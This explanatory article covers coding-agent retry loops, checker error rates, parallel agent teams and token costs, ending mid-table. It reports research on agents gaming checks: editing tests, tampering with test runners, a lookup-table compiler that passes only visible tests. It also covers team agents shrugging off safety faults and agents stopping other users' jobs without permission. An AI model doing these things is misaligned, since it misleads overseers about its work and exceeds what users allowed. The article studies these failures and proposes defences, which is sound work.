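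Sending an agent back with criticism can also make its work worse. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) compared ways of using three model calls on a narrow task in Verus, a tool for proving that programs meet their specifications. Independent fresh attempts succeeded in 59.0% of 144 cases. Revising an earlier answer after the model's own assessment succeeded in 23.6%, slightly below a single fresh attempt at 26.4%. Revision with outside feedback did little better, at 27.1%, while revision with dummy feedback reached 49.3%. The content of the feedback therefore lowered the success rate more than working from an earlier draft did. Results from one task may not hold for coding in general, but they support the shop's loop, which starts a new agent for each attempt.

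### What retrying does to the error rate

Suppose an attempt is right with probability p. The checker accepts right work with probability t and wrong work with probability f. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- The work is right and the checker accepts it, with probability pt.
- The work is wrong and the checker accepts it, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The checker rejects the work, and the loop tries again.

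The chance that any one attempt ends the loop is the sum of the first two, pt + (1 − p)f. As with rolling a die until a six comes up, the expected number of attempts is one divided by that chance:

expected attempts = 1 / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If every attempt is a fresh draw with the same odds, it makes no difference which one the checker finally accepts. The share of accepted work that is wrong is therefore the chance of a wrong acceptance divided by the chance of any acceptance:

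share wrong = (1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Here is the result for a checker that is right 95% of the time in both directions (t = 0.95, f = 0.05):

| Chance that an attempt is right (p) | Expected attempts | Accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.3 | 17.4% |
| 0.05 | 10.5 | 50.0% |

The checker is equally good in every row, but the share of accepted work that is wrong rises from almost none on easy tasks to half on tasks the agent can rarely do. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula for this share, so retrying more can't lower it. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this point about unit tests, which check small pieces of a program. They argued that no amount of retrying can make the result more reliable than the test.

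False rejections are less dangerous than false acceptances, but they still do harm. At p = 0.2, a checker that rejected half of all correct work would raise the expected number of attempts from 4.3 to 7.1 and the share of accepted work that is wrong from 17% to 29%. Halving the false acceptances instead would cut that share from 17% to under 10%.

Most loops also limit the number of attempts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a formula for that case. In the notation above, with a = pt + (1 − p)f and at most N attempts, it is:

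chance of ending with right work = (pt / a) × (1 − (1 − a)^N)

With p = 0.2 and three attempts per task, a hundred tasks would produce about 45 correct changes and 9 wrong ones, and the other 46 tasks would go to Dana.

A rejection can also throw away good work. Suppose a share π of the answers a checker rejects really are wrong. Retrying repairs a fraction R of those and ruins a fraction D of the answers that were right all along. A single retry then helps only if

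πR > (1 − π)D

If 60 of 100 rejected answers are wrong, and retrying fixes 30% of the wrong answers but spoils 40% of the right ones, the loop gains 18 correct answers and loses 16, for a net gain of two. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested several retry policies on 1,319 questions, and none did significantly better than keeping the first answer. In Iyengar's coding example, an agent had one attempt at each of 492 real bug reports. Filtering its fixes through a model judge lowered the share solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good fixes and the agent could not try again.

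### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the odds stay the same. But some tasks are harder than others, and the hard ones get most of the retries. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B's attempts at 128 mathematics problems succeeded 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would be enough to solve 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

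Suppose half the shop's tasks have p = 0.8 and the agent can't do the other half at all. The average is 0.4, and the formula gives about 7% of accepted work as wrong. But with unlimited retries, the checker eventually accepts something for every task, even the impossible ones, so about half of the accepted work is wrong. A limit of three attempts reduces that share to about 14%. The limit in the shop's loop therefore protects quality as well as the budget, and a change that passed on its fifth attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passed on its first.

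Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed the tests. Even when computing was free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the model was weak and the penalty was high, it was zero.

The checker's error rate also depends on which model did the work. Iyengar reports that the HumanEval benchmark's basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes look more like right answers. Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted work from weaker models still contained more errors overall, so upgrading is worthwhile, but the team can't assume that f will stay the same when it changes models.

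The assumption fails most seriously when the agent learns what the checker misses. An attempt in a loop often starts with the last error message or notes on what failed. These can help the agent fix the bug, but they can also show it how to pass the check without fixing the bug. If the chance of fooling the checker rises from 0.05 to 0.5 by some later attempt, then at p = 0.2 about 68% of the work it accepts on that attempt is wrong.

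### Agents that game the check

Reward hacking means satisfying a check while missing its purpose. The refund test fails with "expected 1 email, got 0", and an agent could make it pass by editing the test to expect 0.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much passing tests can overstate how well software works. It gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Each task had a written specification, tests the agent could see and tests it couldn't. Each visible test covered one feature, and the hidden tests combined those features without adding requirements. For a database, the agent might see one test for joining tables and another for grouping rows, while a hidden test did both in a single query.

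Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, whichever of three outer loops ran it (one was a version of Ralph). Running a loop longer did not reliably close this gap, which was wider on bigger projects. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only a modest part of the variation.

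In the most blatant case, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked up the answers. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The outer loop discarded it because the table scored higher.

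Deliberate cheating of that kind was rare. Much more often, the agent built features that worked separately but failed together. In one case, a database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Someone who reads only the test report can't tell the two problems apart, and *SpecBench* counts both as reward hacking. That is a broad use of the term, since many human programmers have shipped software with the second problem without trying to deceive anyone.

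Stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*. But in *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which used tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating, the leading models often cheated, and stronger ones generally cheated more. These results are compatible because a strong model needs a shortcut less often but is better at finding one when it can't pass honestly. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both studies, so the exact rates have probably changed.

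The Qwen team looked for shortcuts in the records of its own agent's training runs. The agent tampered with the tests' expected results in 3.7% of runs and with the software that ran the tests in 8.3%. In 30% it fitted its code too closely to the tests it could see. Runs with these three shortcuts passed less often than the average of 60%, perhaps because agents try them when they are stuck. But in 4.3% of runs the agent retrieved a published solution, and 72% of those runs passed.

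The team then trained the model with a monitor that penalised suspicious actions, such as opening the original fix on the web. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of tasks that the agent passed by such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it passed without them rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The same kind of monitor produced these figures, so a pass that used a shortcut it couldn't recognise would count as legitimate. The Qwen figures are still a good reason to monitor an agent's actions during a run as well as check its results.

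A loop can also let the agent report a faulty test instead of working around it. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) studies agents that have this option. In the shop's loop, the BLOCKED ending could serve that purpose if the instructions mention broken tests as a reason to use it.

### How far to trust a model judge

The 95% checker in the table is better than many real judges. Iyengar found that eight model judges accepted an average of 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones on a set of competition mathematics problems. Under the formula, those rates mean that 12% of accepted work is wrong at p = 0.8 and 69% at p = 0.2.

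Adding more judges didn't help, because they accepted the same wrong answers. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised the acceptance rate to 95.5% for right answers, but also to 53.4% for wrong ones. On a set of graduate-level science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, nine verdicts improved the final answers by up to 4.8 points. A team can find out whether more verdicts would help by having its judge mark a few dozen changes whose quality the team already knows.

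In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) compared model judges with small checking programs written by models, using office tasks in services such as Slack and Box. On one set of results, the programs accepted 3.5% of the wrong work, while the judge accepted 31.7%. But the programs also accepted only 77.8% of the correct work, compared with 98.6% for the judge. If each attempt had a 50% chance of being correct (p = 0.5), a loop using the programs would need about 2.5 attempts per task, and 4% of the work it accepted would be wrong. With the judge, it would need about 1.5 attempts, and 24% would be wrong. On another set of results, the same kind of judge accepted only 2–5% of the wrong work, so anyone applying these rates to a different job should measure them again first.

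Model judges are often better at ranking than at deciding single cases. The Qwen team had models score web pages against checklists of about 26 items. The judges' rankings of eight coding models correlated closely with the human ranking (0.81 to 0.91), but the judges agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual match-ups. A loop has to accept or reject one change at a time, so a judge that is reliable only on average is of little use to it.

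An agent can also learn to exploit a judge. When the Qwen team trained models with judges that looked only at code and screenshots, the models wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser avoided this problem, because extra code doesn't make a broken button work.

Judgments also repeat within a loop, and each one is another chance for error. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images over five turns, with a fresh checker's verdict fed into each next attempt. Of the cases that started with a wrong answer, between 76% and 98.5% had a wrong answer judged "correct" at least once by the fifth turn. A loop that stops at the first "correct" would have stopped on many of those mistakes. Five of the six models finished less accurate than they started. These results may not fully apply to code, where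 a failed test can reveal a checker's mistake.

### What the usual remedies miss

The most direct way to deal with an agent that games the visible tests is to grade its work with hidden ones. The agent can't fit its code to tests it has never seen, and the checker can undo any tampering. In the grading for *FrogNano* (2026), a small coding model, the harness replaces the files that contain the hidden tests with its own copies, so weakening those tests has no effect.

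If the loop reports which hidden test failed and asks for another attempt, however, that test is effectively no longer hidden, so some tests have to be left out of the feedback altogether. A hidden test can also be a poor test. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a hidden check for a fluid simulation that gave full marks to a 134-line program with no simulation in it. The program calculated answers from formulas printed in the specification and set one of the error measures to zero.

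Showing the agent more tests is another option, but the results are mixed. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task shrank from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled with conflicting demands on the same code.

Using a different model as the checker reduces the bias towards familiar-looking answers, but it can't remove mistakes that all the models make, as the answers that fooled six of eight judges show. The checker also has no information about the shop beyond what is in its context. If the issue doesn't mention that refunds in euros need a different template, the second model can miss this for the same reason as the first.

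To guard against tests that check nothing, a team can run each test on the old code, where it must fail, and then on the repaired code, where it must pass. The Qwen team requires this of every test suite it uses in training, but still found suites that tested something unrelated to the task or expected a spelling mistake in the output. The check would also have missed the lookup-table compiler, because its tests would have gone from failing to passing.

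Showing that a check passes correct work gets less attention than showing that it rejects wrong work, and is often more needed. Auditors of the suite with the fluid simulation found 28 defects in its checks, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checks automatically, also errs mainly by rejecting good solutions. Running a known good solution through a new check will expose many of these defects before an agent wastes time on them.

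Checks that run every day can go out of date. Ning and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to leave a record's status unchanged. One checking program had hard-coded the status "Active" from the day it was written. When the record later started out as "Dormant", the program rejected the correct result and accepted a wrong one. Testing the checking programs on changed starting data caught most such faults. Of the 33 programs that passed these tests, 32 went on to deliver the right result in both trial runs, compared with one of the 11 that failed.

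Some tests are also flaky, meaning they pass or fail by chance. If a flaky test passes a bad change 10% of the time and the loop runs it up to five times until it passes, the chance of accepting the change rises to 41%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording every rerun and adding a third result, "indeterminate", for a check that never properly ran. The loop should then repeat the check without changing the agent's work.

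With these remedies, the shop's single line grows into something like this:

```
to check a change:
    put back the team's own version of every existing test
    run the failing test on the old code: it must fail
    run it on the new code: it must pass
    run all the other tests, including some the agent never hears about
    give a model from another family only the issue and the change,
        and ask for the strongest reason to reject it
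    if a step did not run: record INDETERMINATE and repeat that step
```

A fix for the refund email could pass all of this and still send the message before the bank has confirmed the payment, because the test counts emails and the issue doesn't mention timing. Dana might notice if she knows how refunds work and has time to review the pull request closely.

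## Running many agents at once

The shop's loop handles one task at a time. If six unrelated tests fail overnight and each takes an agent half an hour to fix, the last fix is ready at 10:00. Six agents working at the same time could finish by 07:30, but only if the tasks really are separate and the loop can combine their changes.

For the shop, the simplest arrangement is a shared queue. The loop already has a list of tasks, so it can start several agents and give each one the next free task. This works because failed tests and bug reports arrive as separate tasks. But moving the shop to a new payment provider is one large job that has to be split first. A coordinator agent can plan the split, start a sub-agent for each part and collect the results, though sub-agents multiply spending as well as output.

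A developer can also run several complete loops on one code base with no agent in charge. Each agent looks at the state of the project and picks its own task. This takes the least work to build, but the agents need a way to avoid picking the same task.

### Copies, claims and merges

Two agents that edit files in the same folder overwrite each other's work, and each tests its changes against the other's half-finished code. Git, the version-control program that most software projects use, can give each agent its own folder, called a worktree:

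`git worktree add -b refund-email ../refund-email`

This command creates a folder next to the project with its own copy of the files, on a new branch called `refund-email`. A worktree separates only the files, though. If two agents run tests against the same database, one can delete the records the other is counting. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini gave each agent its own container, an isolated environment with its own software and its own clone of the repository.

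Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, also used Git to stop agents from duplicating work. An agent claims a task by adding a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If another agent has already claimed the task, Git's synchronisation forces the second agent to choose a different one. When an agent finishes, it pulls in the other agents' changes, merges them with its own, uploads the result and deletes the task's text file.

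Agents can also mishandle their claims on tasks. At Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, agents coordinated through one shared file and had to lock it before updating it. They held the lock too long, failed to release it or edited the file without it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Carlini's agents locked individual tasks, so an unreleased claim blocked only that task. The shop can avoid most of these problems by having ordinary code assign the tasks and release each claim when the agent's run ends.

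Merging is the last step. Git combines two branches automatically if they changed different parts of the code. If both changed the same lines, it reports a conflict, and a person or an agent has to decide what the merged version should contain. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes a system in which the agent whose change caused the conflict updates its own copy, resolves the conflict there and submits again. Cursor tried passing all work through one integrator agent, but with hundreds of workers it became a bottleneck, so Lin removed it and left the workers to resolve conflicts.

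### Two correct changes that fail together

Git compares text, so it can't detect two changes that contradict each other in different files. Suppose the shop has a function, `order_total`, that returns the price of an order in euros. Two agents start from the same version of the code:

```
before:    order_total(order) returns 20

agent A:   makes order_total return 2000, in cents,
           and updates every page that uses it
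agent B:   adds an email: "We have refunded €" + order_total(order)

merged:    "We have refunded €2000"
```

Agent A's tests pass because it updated every use of the function in its copy of the code. Agent B's test expects "We have refunded €20" and passes because the function in B's copy still returns euros. The agents edited different files, so Git merges both changes without a conflict, and the shop's email to the customer now says €2000 instead of €20. Rerunning B's test on the merged code would catch the error only if the test compares the whole message. A test that only checked whether the email contained "€20" would still pass, because "€2000" contains it.

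The usual protection against clashing changes is a merge queue, which tests each change together with everything ahead of it before letting it into the shared code. If A and B clash and A is ahead, B fails its test and goes back for repair. Fourteen changes can clash in 91 pairs, but the queue needs only fourteen test runs to check them in order. Those runs take four hours and forty minutes if each lasts twenty minutes and they run one after another, and adding agents doesn't shorten that wait.

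### Planning around dependencies

A coordinator can prevent some clashes by controlling the order of the work. Geng and Neubig have a manager agent draw a graph in which an arrow from task u to task v means that v depends on u. If C is the set of tasks already merged, then

v is ready when every task with an arrow to v is in C

The manager assigns only ready tasks. In the shop example, it would mark "add the refund email" as dependent on "return prices in cents", so agent B would start from a copy that already uses cents. This helps only if the manager identifies the dependency.

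Geng and Neubig call each agent in the system an engineer. Each engineer works in its own worktree, receives structured instructions that name the files and functions to work on, and must run the relevant tests before submitting anything. The manager then merges the work and updates the graph. Geng and Neubig compared this team with a single agent on two benchmarks. PaperBench, where the team had two engineers, asks agents to reproduce the main contributions of a research paper. Commit0-Lite, where the team had four, asks them to write Python libraries that pass a set of tests.

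| Benchmark and model | One agent's score | Team's score | Team's cost | Team's running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 2.0× | 1.2× |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 2.4× | 1.2× |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 1.7× | 1.2× |
| Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 4.3× | 2.3× |
| Commit0-Lite, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 2.8× | 2.5× |
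| Commit0-Lite, GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 2.9× | 1.6× |

The team of agents scored higher in all six comparisons, but the gains Geng and Neubig report in their abstract, 25.6 and 14.7 points, both come from one model, MiniMax. The other models gained between 3.6 and 7.4 points. The team was also slower every time, partly because the engineer agents worked in parallel but merging and testing were not done in parallel.

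Some of the gain could come from doing more work, but doubling the single agent's step limit barely helped and sometimes hurt, so letting one agent run longer isn't a substitute. The main comparison doesn't include spending the same money on several independent attempts and keeping the best. Geng and Neubig also advise against trying one agent first and switching to a team if it fails, because the costs add up. But their figures include the cost of both on every task, while a loop with a reliable check would start the team only for tasks the single agent failed.

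The isolated copies mattered. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Geng and Neubig also tried a team whose agents shared one folder and were told to stay out of each other's files. It scored 56.1 on Commit0-Lite, between the scores of the single agent and the team with worktrees. On PaperBench, where the division of work is less obvious, it scored 55.5, worse than a single agent.

More engineers did not always help. Commit0-Lite scores rose from two engineers to four and fell at eight, and on PaperBench, using more than two engineers raised the cost but improved results little. The manager's choices could matter more than the number of engineers. In two runs on the same library, the team passed 34.3% of the tests when the manager assigned a file that much of the code depended on, and 8.7% when it never assigned that file. A single agent passed 17.4%. Geng and Neubig published these results in March 2026,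 and the scores are dated because stronger models have come out since. However, agents using those models still have to wait for merges and tests.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In early 2026 Carlini set sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Each agent ran in a version of the Ralph loop, with no coordinator. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000.

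The resulting compiler is 100,000 lines of code in the language Rust. It can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processors. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites and can compile the game *Doom*.

At first, hundreds of separate tests were failing, and each agent worked on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was effectively one enormous test, so all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was somewhere in that selection, so each agent could look for a different bug in different files. Some pairs of files still worked separately but failed together, and finding them took further tests.

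Carlini also gave some agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added a CI system with stricter rules to block such changes.

The compiler calls GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and its own assembler and linker, which produce the final program file, were still buggy. Even with every optimisation on, the programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's with every optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed, and new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

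Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner concluded that design and stewardship become more important when AI automates the implementation. The "Almost" in the title of the trade site InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is accurate. Carlini wrote no compiler code, but he spent most of his effort on tests and feedback for the agents, and his GCC trick got them past the point where all sixteen were stuck. C also has decades of test suites and a working compiler to compare against, while the shop has no correct reference that can settle whether a refund email is right.

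### Thousands of agents and a browser

Cursor's trial, published in January 2026, was much larger and less tidy. After the shared file failed, Lin let agents update it without locks. That removed some of the waiting, but with no one in charge the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin then separated planning from coding. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the final design, in which one planner is responsible for the whole project and hands parts of it to sub-planners. Each worker takes one task, completes it in its own copy of the repository without talking to other workers, and sends back a note with its results and concerns.

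The agents, mostly running OpenAI's GPT-5.2, worked on a web browser for nearly a week without human steering. In his first post, Lin mentioned hundreds of agents and over a million lines of code. But he told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents ran at the peak, with roughly 300 on each machine, and Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced more than three million lines of code.

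Cursor's posts don't give a price for the project, only "trillions of tokens". During a demonstration for Willison, the counter on a single machine showed 12.9 billion input tokens after 46 hours, more than six times the input for the whole compiler. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) described such projects as expensive, buggy and not ready for production.

The browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, though a little slowly. It couldn't run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because one agent had turned JavaScript off while other agents were still building support for it. A Cursor engineer told Goldman that he wouldn't replace Chrome with the browser.

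Critics objected more to the announcement than to the browser. Truell had described its rendering engine as "from-scratch", with a custom JavaScript engine. Hacker News user nindalf pointed out that the project relied on existing, human-written libraries for reading web pages and running JavaScript, and complained that it didn't compile. Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, answered that he had fixed the build errors and begun removing the libraries. He added that the custom JavaScript engine was real but had started as a copy of his own earlier project. Jason Gorman, who runs a software consultancy, saw the episode as proof that scaling up AI agents produces broken software, according to Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*.

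The libraries show how little oversight the agents had. Lin's instructions never specified which parts the agents had to write themselves. One agent apparently added a ready-made JavaScript engine to avoid waiting for other agents to finish building one, and planned to remove it later.

Lin deliberately accepted some of the broken builds as a trade-off. When he required every change to be fully correct, one small error could stop the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and interfered with each other's work. He allowed a small, steady rate of errors instead, and the system reached about 1,000 saved changes an hour. Lin acknowledges that this approach needs a separate clean-up pass before any release. The approach suits a research project better than the shop, whose customers use whatever is on the main branch.

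The most damaging comparison came from a lone programmer who posts as embedding-shapes. Annoyed by the publicity, the programmer used one Codex agent to build a simple browser in three days. Willison (2026) reports in his posts tagged *browser-challenge* that it had 20,000 lines of code and used no outside Rust libraries. He puts Cursor's version at about 1.6 million lines, eighty times as many. Willison had assumed that a browser would require an elaborate system of agents. When he opened his blog in the smaller browser, one image was missing but nearly everything else was in the right place.

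This comparison is rough because it rests on opening a few pages, and Cursor was testing its coordination system rather than trying to write the shortest browser. A person also directed the agent throughout the small project, unlike in Cursor's run. Still, the comparison is good evidence that lines of code and the number of agents are poor measures of progress. Cursor later released a version of its system to customers, so it had a commercial interest in the trial, as Anthropic did in the compiler.

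### When the problem belongs to no one

Lin's early agents avoided responsibility for the project as a whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes teams less safe than single agents. It built on earlier research, published by Anthropic, in which teams found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

In the two software tasks, a manager split the work among eight coders, all running the same model, who couldn't message each other. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because treating 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test set of 100 already raises the average to $1,445. The other task was to write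 a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation and attract many views, although most of the popular articles were misinformation. The researchers ran each setup about thirty times with each of five Claude models.

On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team of agents than for a single agent when both ran Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points for two weaker models. On the recommender task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. People running agents therefore can't infer how a group will behave on a new task from how a single agent behaves, or from how a group behaved on another task.

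One possible reason, based on the agents' records, is that agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data. When they did find that it missed sick patients, they were also less likely to try to fix it. Some argued that the problem didn't matter or belonged to another agent. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task and 16% on the recommender, though the latter was not statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviours but did not assign them, so even the 84% figure doesn't prove that they caused the gap.

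The table shows how much each change raised the safety score above that of the basic team, in percentage points across the five models.

| Setup | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

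The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. Using the safety lead and the document together worked best, though on the recommender this closed only about two thirds of the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

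Making every coder responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. That fits Lin's experience, in which many agents abandoned their tasks to fix the same error. An agent that stays within its task is usually doing what its user wants, so it is better to give one agent a wider task than to give eight agents vague ones.

The division of labour resembles that of Cursor and of Geng and Neubig, but the tasks were less realistic. Each was small enough for one agent and forced a choice between two incompatible goals. In the shop, most tasks have a right answer that a test can check. The result matters more for requirements that don't belong to any one task, such as never sending a customer two emails about the same refund. Agents can also follow each other's example. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI agents, one agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue an attack, according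 to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

### Agents that work for different people

All the agents in those trials shared a goal, but in a company, Dana's loop may compete with a colleague's for the same budget or test machines. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served all users with teams in which each agent served a different user. It used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

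In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared a token budget too small for all their jobs. Teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5, while the coordinator achieved 64% and 32%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per trial, which Opus 5 never did.

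Agents did not always read their messages in time. In another setting, personal assistants filled a shared food order or booked a trip together, and one user had a special request. The agent that placed the order was sent the request in at least 94% of cases, but the message reached its context window before it placed the order in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed trials with a software rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule.

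The setting closest to a real loop was a merge queue. Four agents each had to fix a pull request and merge it before a release deadline, using one or two shared CI machines that couldn't test everything in time. The teams merged 81% of the best achievable value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinator merged 92% and 93%. The coordinator merged pull requests almost exactly in order of importance, which the teams often didn't do.

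The coordinator had an advantage because it saw all four users' requests and could judge their importance, so the experiment tests the effect of splitting up information more than the agents' willingness to cooperate. It also used only three merge-queue scenarios, and the researchers chose how much each pull request was worth. Still, the split resembles real work, where developers tend to tell an agent why their own change is urgent but not why other people's changes are.

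In the hardest scenario, adding a lead agent without further guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's result from 65% to 38%. When Paliskara and colleagues instead gave the agents the release manager's order of priority, the Opus 5 team reached 97% without a lead. Sonnet 5 agents did about as well once they were also told to drop the least important pull request. The researchers ran these versions only about five times per scenario, so the exact figures are uncertain. Dana and her colleague could try the same remedy by keeping one priority list that both loops read before using the test machines.

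## How the cost of a loop adds up

On Monday the shop's loop ended with the status BUDGET SPENT. To set that budget sensibly, the team has to know what a run costs. Most of the tokens in a long run are text the agent has already processed, because the model retains no context between requests and the harness has to resend all of it each time.

### The arithmetic of re-reading

Let a turn be one request to the model, together with any tool call that follows it. An agent starts with a context of c tokens, which holds its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the task. Each turn adds d tokens, such as the model's reply and the output of a test. The first turn reads c tokens, the second c + d, the third c + 2d, and so on. Over n turns the agent reads

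nc + dn(n − 1)/2 tokens

If a run starts with a context of c = 20,000 tokens and each turn adds d = 2,000, the model reads 3.45 million tokens over 50 turns, although the context grows to only 118,000. Splitting the same 50 turns into five runs of 10, each starting with a fresh context, reduces the total to 1.45 million.

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. In this example it exceeds the first after 21 turns, and the agent reads 11.9 million tokens in a run of 100 turns, more than three times as many as in a run of 50.

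The comparison is fair only if five short runs get as much done as one long run. A new agent has to relearn the code at the start of each short run, but all five agents could take eight extra turns each and together still read less than the agent in the long run.

### What caching changes

Prompt caching lowers the price of this repetition. The provider stores the processed form of a prompt's opening text and charges less for that text when a later request begins with it. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. Writing text to the cache costs $5 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.20, a twentieth of the normal price. The stored text expires after five minutes, or after an hour if the customer pays $8 per million tokens to write it.

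With caching, each turn writes only its new tokens to the cache and reads the rest from it. The table shows how this affects the cost of the two versions of the work.

| | One run of 50 turns | Five fresh runs of 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 3.45 million | 1.45 million |
| Input cost without caching | $13.80 | $5.80 |
| Writing new text to the cache | $0.59 | $0.95 |
| Reading text back from the cache | $0.67 | $0.25 |
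| Input cost with caching | $1.26 | $1.20 |

Caching makes the long run eleven times cheaper but the short runs only about five times cheaper, because each fresh agent has to write its starting context to the cache again instead of reusing cheap cached text. This nearly eliminates the price advantage of fresh starts. If each short run needs even one extra turn to work out where the task stands, the five together cost more than the long run. A run that opens with identical text within five minutes of the previous one can reuse part of the cache, which would bring the total for the five down to about $0.82. Either way, the saving is too small and uncertain to be the main reason for restarting agents Ralph-style.

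These figures leave out the model's output, which costs $20 per million tokens. If 500 of the 2,000 new tokens in each turn are output, the long run costs $1.76 and each short run $0.34. Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session costs $0.58, but it assumes only 50,000 input tokens, a total the agent above passes on its third turn.

How much a price cut saves also depends on caching. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the saving over Opus 5 at 40% on typical workloads. According to Vonk's *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), input and output became 20% cheaper per token and cache reads 60% cheaper. Anthropic also expects the new model to use fewer tokens. Even with the same number of tokens, the 50-turn run costs 42% less than on Opus 5, and the 10-turn run 30% less. In *Claude Opus 5.5 の「40%安い」は、キャッシュの当たり方で24%にも59%にもなった* (2026), the developer suwa_nobu got savings of 24% to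 59%, depending on cache hits.

### How often the loop runs

Even a 34-cent run can become expensive when a scheduler repeats it. A 10-turn run scheduled every five minutes happens 288 times a day and reads about 84 million tokens in total. Scheduled every hour, it reads about 7 million. Without caching, the daily input cost on Opus 5.5 would be $334 for the five-minute schedule and $28 for the hourly one. The table gives the input cost for four of Anthropic's models, with caching in the last three columns.

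| Model | One run, no caching | One run, caching | A day, hourly | A day, every five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
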